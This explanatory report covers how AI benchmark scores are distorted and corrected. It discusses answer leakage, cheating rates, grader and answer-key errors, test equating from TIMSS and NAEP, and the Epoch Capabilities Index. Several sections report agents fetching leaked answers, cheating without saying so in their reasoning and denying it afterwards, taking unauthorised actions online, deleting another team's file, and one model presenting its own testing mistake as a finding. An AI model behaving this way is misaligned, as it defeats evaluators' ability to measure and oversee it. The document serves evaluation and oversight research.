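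Even heavy leakage doesn't always inflate a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on. An agent from the company Valyu found no leaked answers to the same questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. On a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles, the Valyu agent's leakage rate was 78%.

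Agents sometimes look for a benchmark's answers on purpose. In a transcript from *Glasseek* (2026), a search agent working on a BrowseComp question noticed a Hugging Face dataset entry, wrote that the entry might contain the answer, opened it and used the answer it found.

### How often models cheat

Copying from the web is one form of what evaluators call cheating, which means reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or wasn't meant to allow. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters on a simulated system without going outside set limits. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched for published solutions, and others probed the software that ran the test.

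The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates mostly measure attempts. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the capability results it publishes. Agents have occasionally gone beyond the test. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that some took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

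In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. InternetUA's Ukrainian report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

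The two Gemini models come from the same company, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how much checking a score needs. Subtracting these rates from a score on another benchmark would not correct it, because Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries in ways that might not affect a score elsewhere. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

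### Mistakes in the grader

Tool-calling benchmarks test whether an agent can operate software for a user, for example to cancel a booking in a database. An automatic grader decides whether the agent succeeded. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts read full transcripts of 496 tasks from four of these benchmarks, at about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the grader on 92 tasks (18.5%).

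| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Compares databases and checks the wording of replies | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | An AI model checks the answer against expected claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Compares tool calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | An AI model judges the transcript and the answer | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

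Fixed rules and AI judges both produced many grading errors. In one τ²-Bench task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without processing either return. The database was unchanged, but the grader had no instruction to check for the returns and passed the agent.

More often, though, the τ²-Bench grader was too strict. In eight of its 11 mistakes, it rejected work that the experts accepted. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran only one model on each benchmark, and another model might have exposed different mistakes. They also use the audit to argue for their own benchmark, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit.

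The AI judge in LiveMCPBench writes new marking criteria every time it grades a task. Over 23 complete runs of the same set-up on the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Marking each task by flipping a weighted coin would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so the real runs were no steadier than that. The agent also behaved differently from run to run, so the judge doesn't account for all of the variation.

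Few evaluators have 11 minutes of expert time for each task, and some agents' transcripts are too long for anyone to read. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tried using AI models as *scanners*, each told to look for one type of flaw: answers left within the agent's reach, broken tools, questions that are easy to guess, or unclear answer formats.

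One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the label of the orange line in the resulting graph. The agent read the label in the plotting code without running all three scripts. Its answer matched the key, so only the transcript showed that it had skipped the work. In SWE-bench Verified, the scanners also found agents reading the human-written fix in a project's history.

Mohl and colleagues used two scanner models and checked a sample of their verdicts by hand. When a flag from either model counted, the scanners caught between 61% and 93% of confirmed flaws, depending on the type of flaw, but they also flagged 13% to 20% of the transcripts without that flaw. Since most transcripts are sound, false alarms can outnumber real finds. The published figures imply that only about one in seven flags for broken tools was correct. The human graders could see the scanners' output,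 which may have inflated their agreement with the scanners. At present, scanners are useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A wrong answer key is easy to miss because people treat the key as the truth. In another τ²-Bench task, a user wanted to cancel two flight bookings and know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly said $708. It also did everything else right, but it failed the task because the key required the number 1628, which included the cost of the bookings the user was cancelling.

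Strong models can expose errors that the question writers missed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and a typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the researchers asked the experts to check, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. Its final score with web search was 49 out of 50. After the runs, the researchers also found that two questions left some conventions open, so they adjusted the answer key to allow for the agents' choices.

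Without that recheck, Astra would have lost marks for being more accurate than the key. But a recheck that starts from answers marked wrong won't find questions on which the model and the expert made the same mistake.

### How far to trust the record

An AI transcript usually contains the harness's log of tool calls and their results, along with the model's written reasoning. The log is like Victoria's notebooks, which recorded what students entered and what the software returned, while the reasoning is more like a student's written working. The log is stronger evidence because the model doesn't control what the harness records.

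In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When asked afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A confession in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of one doesn't show that the answer was earned. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), a different Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

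Even a complete log can't show what a model memorised during training. In one cybersecurity task that Mohl and colleagues reviewed, an agent used a secret key that appeared nowhere in its instructions or tool results, and that it had apparently memorised from public material. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine for certain whether this was a flaw in the test or fair use of public knowledge. Test designers should settle such cases in advance in the construct statement.

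### A review procedure

Before the run, evaluators should restrict the sources an agent can reach. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filters, because no single list of blocked addresses is complete. Valyu's results show that the list should include the sources of the questions as well as copies of the test. Wang and colleagues would give every agent the same closed collection of documents, which makes models easier to compare but no longer tests how well they search the live web. Unpublished questions also help until their solutions are published, as happened with one solution in *TheoPhysEval* after the experiments.

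After the run, somebody should read a sample of transcripts. Suppose 5% of them contain a flaw and a human reader notices 80% of flaws. The reader then has a 4% chance of finding a flaw in any one transcript, and a chance of 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%, of finding none in 75. So finding no flaws in 75 transcripts is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Mohl and colleagues recommend 75 transcripts for human readers and about 120 for a scanner that catches only half of the flaws. The sample should include passes, which can reveal leaks and lenient grading, and failures, which can reveal wrong answer keys and broken tools.

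Evaluators can test the grader with little effort by running an agent that does nothing except stop immediately or return an empty answer. It should normally score zero, so a pass suggests a task like the one with the two unreturned orders. Tasks where the right action is to change nothing, such as when a customer isn't entitled to a refund, need a further check, such as whether the agent explained why. Evaluators can also run an agent that sees only the question and guesses. On CORE-Bench, models sometimes got the answer right by assuming that a paper would report a p-value of "<0.05".

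Experts should then recheck the answer key. They should start with items on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, but also include a random sample of the items marked right. It would help to show them the key's answer and the model's answer side by side without saying which is which.

Evaluators must then decide how to count the runs in which the model cheated, and their choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The effect can also be large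 across many models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 41.5% on a cybersecurity benchmark, which fell to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

An invented example shows what a report could include. A grader marks 150 of a model's 200 answers right, or 75%. A review finds five that the grader shouldn't have passed and eight that it failed only because the answer key was wrong, so the corrected number of right answers is 153. The model copied 16 of those 153 from the web.

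| Treatment of the 16 copied answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as right | 153 of 200 (76.5%) |
| Count them as wrong | 137 of 200 (68.5%) |
| Leave those items out | 137 of 184 (74.5%) |
| Run them again with the source blocked (nine succeed) | 146 of 200 (73.0%) |

Counting the copied answers as wrong assumes the model couldn't have solved any of those items on its own. Leaving them out assumes they were about as hard as the rest, and it can remove the most informative items, as METR found when it lost its data on several long tasks. Running them again avoids both assumptions if the evaluator can block every route to the answers. Whichever figure is the main result, the report should also give the original 75% and say how many items account for each change.

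## Keeping scores comparable when tools change

Evaluators usually want to compare a score they trust with an older one. If the rules on tools changed between the two tests, part of any rise may come from the tools, and even perfect marking can't show how much. Exam bodies have the same problem whenever they change the conditions of a test that tracks standards over time. They either keep some old questions under the old conditions or run both sets of conditions side by side.

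### Anchor items and equating

A testing company can't reuse one test forever, because candidates would learn the questions, but no two versions are equally hard. *Equating* means adjusting scores from different versions of a test so that people can compare them. In an example from Cook and Eignor's *IRT Equating Methods*, 45 marks on a new version correspond to about 43 on a harder old one, so both earn 660 on a scale from 200 to 800.

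Testers need a way to tell whether high scores come from an easy paper or a strong group of candidates. They can give both versions to the same people, or give each version to one of two randomly formed groups. Often neither is practical, so different groups take different versions that share some questions, called *anchor items*. Suppose last year's students averaged 55% on their paper and this year's averaged 60% on theirs. If both groups did equally well on the anchor items, this year's paper was probably easier. If this year's group also did better on the anchor items, the students were probably stronger. Cook and Eignor advise that the set of anchor items should resemble the rest of the test and be at least a fifth as long as the whole test.

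Equating corrects for small differences in difficulty between tests of the same ability. By the strict standard that the psychometrician Frederic Lord set in 1977, equating succeeds only if no candidate has a reason to prefer one version. Calculators make that standard hard to meet. When Bridgeman and colleagues let a random half of their sample use calculators on SAT questions, students who routinely used calculators on classroom tests had a relative advantage, which gave them a reason to prefer the calculator version.

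Calculators also affect the anchor items. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, reported two studies of SAT mathematics items that candidates could answer with or without a calculator. One, on the difficulty of individual items, found that some became unsuitable for a test that permits calculators because they measured quite different skills when a student had one. For example, an invented item might ask which is larger, 17/23 or 20/27. Without a calculator, a student has to know how to compare fractions, for instance by working out that 17 × 27 = 459 is less than 20 × 23 = 460. With one, the student does two divisions and picks the larger decimal. The item can't link a test with calculators to a test without them because it measures a different skill in each.

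The other study examined equating with anchor items. Because calculators make some items easier, Dorans and Lawrence concluded that either both groups or neither must use calculators on the anchor items. Otherwise the group with calculators seems more able than it is. Its test then seems harder than it was, and equating raises the group's scores on the whole test.

They also describe a special equating study for making the adjustment. Any such study has to compare the same items with and without calculators. If one randomly formed group averages 12 out of 20 on the anchor items without calculators and another averages 13 with them, the extra mark comes from the calculator. Testers can allow for it before they compare this year's candidates with last year's. They should measure the effect on the anchor items they intend to use, because in the SAT experiment by Bridgeman and colleagues, calculators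 raised scores on some items and lowered them on others.

### The Rasch model

The simplest way to estimate how much a tool distorts a comparison is the *Rasch model*. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that relate a person's ability to their chance of answering each item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (the Greek letter theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. In words, the probability of a correct answer is one divided by the sum of one and e raised to the power of minus the difference between ability and difficulty. The same equation has a simpler form:

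ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and its unit is the *logit*. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one logit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two logits above.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Some software sets it at the average ability of whichever group took the test. Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 anchor items, whose average difficulty is 0.76 logits in one group's results and 0.43 in another's. The items are the same, so the second group must be 0.33 logits more able on average. Testers add 0.33 to all of the second group's ability and difficulty estimates to put both groups on one scale.

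But the items would look easier by the same amount if the two groups were equally able and calculators had helped the second by 0.33 logits. The formula has no term for calculator use. As Foy, Galia and Li explain in *Scaling the Data from the TIMSS 2007 Mathematics and Science Assessments*, such models assume that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's proficiency and the item's own properties, not on the test conditions.

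### When only the new model has tools

Suppose a model and its successor are equally able, and each solves 50% of a set of anchor items without tools and 70% with them. An evaluator tested the old model without tools and tests the new one with them. If every anchor item has a difficulty of zero, the old model's estimated ability is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the new model's is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 logits. The evaluator therefore reports progress of 0.85 logits, all of it due to the tool. If the items varied in difficulty, the same percentages would produce a somewhat larger error.

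The error also spreads to new items and later models. If the new model takes some new items with tools, the evaluator will overestimate their difficulty by 0.85 logits compared with the old scale. Every later model that takes only those items with tools will show the same false gain. Some harness changes have larger effects. By the same calculation, the one that nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench was worth about 1.6 logits.

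To avoid the error, the evaluator has to run at least one model in both conditions. In the next example, also invented, the new model is better than the old one, and the evaluator has run both models in both conditions. The numbers in brackets are abilities in logits.

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% (0.00) | 70% (0.85) | 0.85 |
| New model | 60% (0.41) | 80% (1.39) | 0.98 |
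| New model's lead | 0.41 | 0.54 | |

Comparing the old model without tools to the new model with tools would give the new model a lead of 1.39 logits. Running the old model once more, with tools, allows a comparison of the two systems with tools and reduces the lead to 0.54. Comparing the models alone requires the new model's score without tools and gives a lead of 0.41. If the old model is no longer available, only the comparison without tools is possible.

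It is safer to run several models from different developers both with and without the tool than to run only one. Running one model both ways and subtracting its gain of 0.85 from every other model's score with tools would save money, but it assumes the tool helps all models equally. The PHREEQC chemistry simulator helped five models but hurt a sixth.

The correction has a margin of error. If a model scores 50% on 200 anchor items without the tool and 70% with it, the tool's effect is between about 0.4 and 1.3 logits, treating the two runs as independent. Comparing the runs item by item should narrow that range, but the evaluator still has to include the remaining uncertainty when comparing scores from before and after the change.

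A model can easily be run a second time, but Cook and Eignor consider it impractical to have the same candidates take two versions of a test like the SAT, because people would need a reason to take both.

None of this helps if the tool has changed what the items measure. Cook and Eignor say that tests of different abilities can't be equated. If the tool now does the work on most of the items, the evaluator should end the old trend line and start a new one.

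### How two large surveys protected their trends

TIMSS, the international survey of mathematics and science, did not allow calculators in its eighth-grade tests in 1995 and 1999. The organisers wanted to allow them in 2003 while keeping the results comparable with those years. Neidorf and Garden explain in *Developing the TIMSS 2003 Mathematics and Science Assessment and Scoring Guides* that the organisers divided each student's booklet into two parts with a break between them. The first part contained old items, which all students answered without a calculator. The second contained new items, and each country could decide whether to allow calculators for that part. The mathematics test had 79 old items and 115 new ones.

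The separation wasn't quite complete, because the organisers also placed two of the six blocks of old mathematics items after the break, each in one booklet, to balance the design. In countries that allowed calculators, students with those booklets could presumably use them on those items. Old mathematics blocks appeared in 20 places across all the booklets, and only these two were after the break, so the effect on the trend was probably small.

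The organisers did split other items. Many students had run out of time at the end of each part, so items there looked harder than the same items placed earlier. *Scaling Methods and Procedures for the TIMSS 2003 Mathematics and Science Scales* describes how an item in one of those end positions was treated as a separate item with its own difficulty. An evaluator can do the same for tools, giving an item one difficulty without a code interpreter and another with it, as long as some models have taken it both ways.

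In 2007 TIMSS gave students more time, which made scores hard to compare with earlier ones, as a new tool would. Eighth graders got 22.5 minutes for each block of items, up from 15. Ruddock, O'Sullivan and colleagues report in *Developing the TIMSS 2007 Mathematics and Science Assessments and Scoring Guides* that countries that wanted to compare their results with 2003 had to give some of the old booklets again under the old conditions. The organisers gave the old and new booklets to comparable random samples of students.

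The 52 eighth-grade mathematics items that appeared in both sets of booklets were slightly easier in the new ones, where students answered 45.8% correctly, compared with 44.6% in the old ones. The difference is only about 0.05 logits, but Foy and colleagues decided they couldn't treat the items as unchanged. They estimated separate difficulties for the items in the new booklets and used the old booklets to measure the change since 2003. Without the old booklets, the effect of the extra time would have been mistaken for a small improvement in mathematics.

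The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, did something similar when it moved from paper to tablets. In 2017 the organisers randomly assigned students within each school to paper or tablet. The national samples included roughly 40,000 students on paper and 150,000 on tablets for each subject and grade, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES, 2018). Although this change did not involve calculators, the method applies to any new test condition.

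According to its account of the mathematics test, NAEP linked the 2017 results to earlier years in two steps. It first used paper questions repeated from 2015 to connect the 2017 paper results to the old trend. It could then align the tablet results with the paper results because the two groups taking the test were equivalent. NAEP didn't have to assume that a question was equally hard in both formats.

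When NAEP moved its tests for 17- and 18-year-olds from paper to tablets in 2019, students answered 43.7% of 113 mathematics questions correctly on paper but only 41.1% on tablets. NAEP adjusted the tablet scores to have the same average and spread as the paper scores. It then checked that the two sets agreed for both weak and strong students, and found no significant difference for any major group. It also included the uncertainty from this adjustment in its margins of error.

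Aligning groups in this way makes their averages agree even if the two versions measure different abilities. If students had used a CAS in one version, the adjustment could have given both versions the same average and spread even though one measured algebra and the other measured typing. The checks on different groups of students offer some protection against this, but testers also have to examine the items.

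Sometimes a side-by-side run shows that scores need no adjustment. In 2024 some students took the test for that age group on Microsoft Surface Pro tablets and others on Chromebooks. Donoghue and Xu's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading* reports average scores of 37.8% and 37.7% on the 182 mathematics questions, a difference well within what chance could produce. The organisers treated the questions as equally hard on both devices and combined the results.

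### One scale for many AI benchmarks

AI researchers often have to compare models that didn't take the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a method close to the Rasch model to put both on a single scale. Their 179 models had 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

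score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The *slope* α is how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. If every slope were 1, this would be the Rasch model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items.

Models tested on several benchmarks serve the same purpose as anchor items. Suppose one model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The new benchmark is then about 2.2 logits harder. This estimate lets us compare a later model tested only on the new benchmark with an earlier one tested only on the old.

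Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Methodology*, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the floor or ceiling reveal little about ability. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and makes a similar correction for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions.

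The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and that each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. Tools and harnesses can make the second assumption false. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. Other scores come from outside leaderboards or developers, and Ho and colleagues say that external sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This favours models that people have tested in more ways.

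How a tool affects the index depends on which models use it. If all models use the same tool on a benchmark, the benchmark is just rated as easier. If only newer models use it, the index counts the gain as capability. If one model uses it on one benchmark, the result is mostly an unusually high score that the formula can't explain.

The slope determines how much such a gain changes a model's index score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on the index but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a tool raised a model's score from 50% to 70% on one of them, and that benchmark were the only evidence, the model would gain about 11 index points if it were WeirdML but only about 4 if it were ARC-AGI. Eleven points is more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The model's scores on other benchmarks would reduce the error, unless the tool had raised many of them too.

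One remedy is to treat the versions of a benchmark with and without tools as two separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI already has separate entries for the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But this works only if enough models have taken both versions, or are linked through other benchmarks run under known conditions. Epoch AI's web summary, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lists better systems for like-for-like comparisons as future work.

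### Few models, many of them related

Item response methods were designed for large numbers of people. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 candidates per item for a statistical model more complex than Rasch, and that some testers accepted 1,800. A benchmark may have results from only a few dozen AI models. Even with the Rasch model, results from 35 AI models would estimate an item's difficulty only to within about 0.7 logits either way, which is nearly as large as the tool effect in the 50% to 70% example. Running the same AI models repeatedly reduces the noise in each result but doesn't add test-takers.

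Ho and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using average scores on whole benchmarks. They need to estimate only 255 numbers (a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark) from their 1,324 scores. But the result depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice. Averages also hide which questions a tool has changed. The researchers would like to use results on individual questions, but these aren't published for many benchmarks.

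The objection that related models may make the same mistakes is harder to answer. Ho and colleagues found signs of this. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI combines different settings of the same model into one entry, which removes the closest duplicates. But successive models from one company still count separately, so the published ranges are probably too narrow.

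These patterns also count against using a single number. The researchers accept that capability has several dimensions, but reply that one number predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It also matched METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The time horizons were a useful independent check in 2025, but they no longer are, because Epoch AI has since added them to the index.

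Another response is to fit more than one ability score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the index to four abilities and adds human results. The post's rationale is that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent.

Adding dimensions or improving the fit wouldn't remove the effect of tools. If newer models had better harnesses on most benchmarks, their scores would rise together, and a single number per model would predict them very well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the gains came from the models themselves.

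This matters most when people use the index to look for sudden changes. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress among leading models nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. In tests on simulated data, their method detected an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none, so they recommend treating any alarm as a reason to investigate. The simulations varied the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up, but not the test conditions. If many developers adopted better harnesses at about the same time, that could also look like an acceleration. An analyst could check by running a few older models in the new harnesses on the benchmarks where scores had risen most.

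## Checking scores against real work and retiring worn-out tests

To check that a test measures what they intended, designers have to compare its scores with something outside the test. Equating can't show this, because it only puts two versions of a test on one scale. Scores should agree with other measures of the same ability (*convergent validity*), agree less with measures of different abilities (*discriminant validity*), and predict how test-takers later do at the real task (*predictive validity*). For example, if a designer rewrites a mathematics benchmark on the assumption that every model has a code interpreter, the new questions may be hard and free of errors, yet rank models mainly by how well they program.

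### Agreement and prediction

Researchers often compare two rankings with the *Spearman correlation*. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means the sum over all models. Suppose the rewritten benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and another mathematics benchmark swaps only the first two. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A programming benchmark ranks them B, C, A, E, D, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.6.

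The designer hopes for this pattern, but five models are too few to establish it. Two unrelated rankings of five models would correlate at 0.6 or higher by chance about one time in six. Better models also tend to do better at everything, so scores on a mathematics test will correlate with scores on a programming test even if both tests are sound.

Prediction is harder to check because somebody has to wait for the outcome and measure it. Exam bodies have had decades to find out whether calculators changed what admission tests predict, but good evidence is scarce. The SAT began allowing calculators in its 1994 revision, and Brent Bridgeman and two colleagues reported in 2000 that the revised test predicted first-year college grades about as well as the old one. That is reassuring about the revision as a whole, but the revision also changed some question types, so the result doesn't isolate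 the effect of calculators. Colleges also have grades only for the students they admitted, much as Hume knew only how the engineers he hired turned out.

### Benchmarks that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the first two checks to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities and 39 were meant to measure safety. Because benchmark papers describe what they are meant to measure in many different ways, the researchers took a short phrase from each paper and grouped similar phrases under one label. This produced four capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", and seven safety labels, such as "bias" and "refusal".

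The researchers ran each model on up to 1,000 items per benchmark, ranked the models, and calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of benchmarks. They then set aside eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the models, and on another four, formatting problems had made the rankings disagree with those from an earlier study.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but benchmarks with different labels usually agreed about as well, except in the case of summarisation. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark agreed on the order of models about as closely as two reasoning benchmarks did. The researchers also used the Rasch model to check whether giving each AI model two ability scores, one per benchmark, predicted its answers better than a single shared score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved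 the prediction by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one. The labels may describe different abilities, but the benchmarks give little evidence of it.

The safety labels had the opposite problem. Benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often correlated weakly with others under the same label, and sometimes negatively. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. But a single bias score probably doesn't measure bias in general.

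BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

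The discriminant check also clearly succeeded in one case. Refusal benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise them for refusing harmless ones. Models that scored well on the first tended to score badly on the second. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on a refusal benchmark but score badly on an over-refusal benchmark, as the designers of the over-refusal benchmarks intended.

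The finding most relevant to tools is that, among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks with the same answer format (multiple choice, exact match, or free text marked by an AI judge) tended to rank models alike. In a regression across all pairs, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. When the researchers divided the formats only by whether an AI model did the marking, sharing a label no longer predicted agreement.

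A harness could have the same effect. If a new agent benchmark and an old one run in the same harness, their scores may agree because some models work well in that harness. A designer should therefore look for agreement with a test that measures the same ability in a different way. The study can't show how large this effect would be because it included only single-turn tasks. It also didn't correct for general ability, which is probably one reason the capability labels looked so alike.

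The study's patterns held for models released before and after October 2024. The full data collection took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but the results are public, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings with much less computing.

### Two models level on an index and 17 points apart

If all the benchmarks in a comparison share a weakness, their agreement won't reveal it. Epoch AI has therefore supplemented its Capabilities Index by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It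 had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch marked the results against a list of the qualities it expects from employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would be content to hand the task over to a model that met 100%. The unmet requirements can matter more than their 35% share suggests. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who submitted that report would have to redo it, even if the rest was good.

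*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a second round of hand-marked work in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two models roughly tied on Epoch's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's index score as 174, a record. None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for employees. In October, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and the same 65% on the hand-marked work. If the tasks and marking were comparable in both rounds, the newer Astra gained about five points on the index without improving at Epoch's work.

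The 17-point gap is much less certain than the same gap would be on a large benchmark. If a round has 11 tasks and the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 0 to 34. Epoch's staff also set the standard themselves, and another organisation might care about different things.

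Even so, there are good reasons to expect gaps like this. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models towards particular benchmarks. An index can also hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on an index of software benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher on software, at 167.

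Another test of professional work ranks the November models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they call it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. The two tests could both be valid, since "real work" is as broad a label as "bias". A law firm should probably give more weight to GDPx, and a small research institute to Epoch's tasks. The best check for either would be to test the models on a few dozen of its own tasks.

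Results also depend on how much credit a test gives for unfinished work. The Decoder reports on a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks on which Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A stronger model therefore looks nearly ready when judged by its average partial marks, but almost useless when judged by the share of tasks it fully solved. A buyer needs both figures, and ideally the time a person would take to find and fix the mistakes.

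### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

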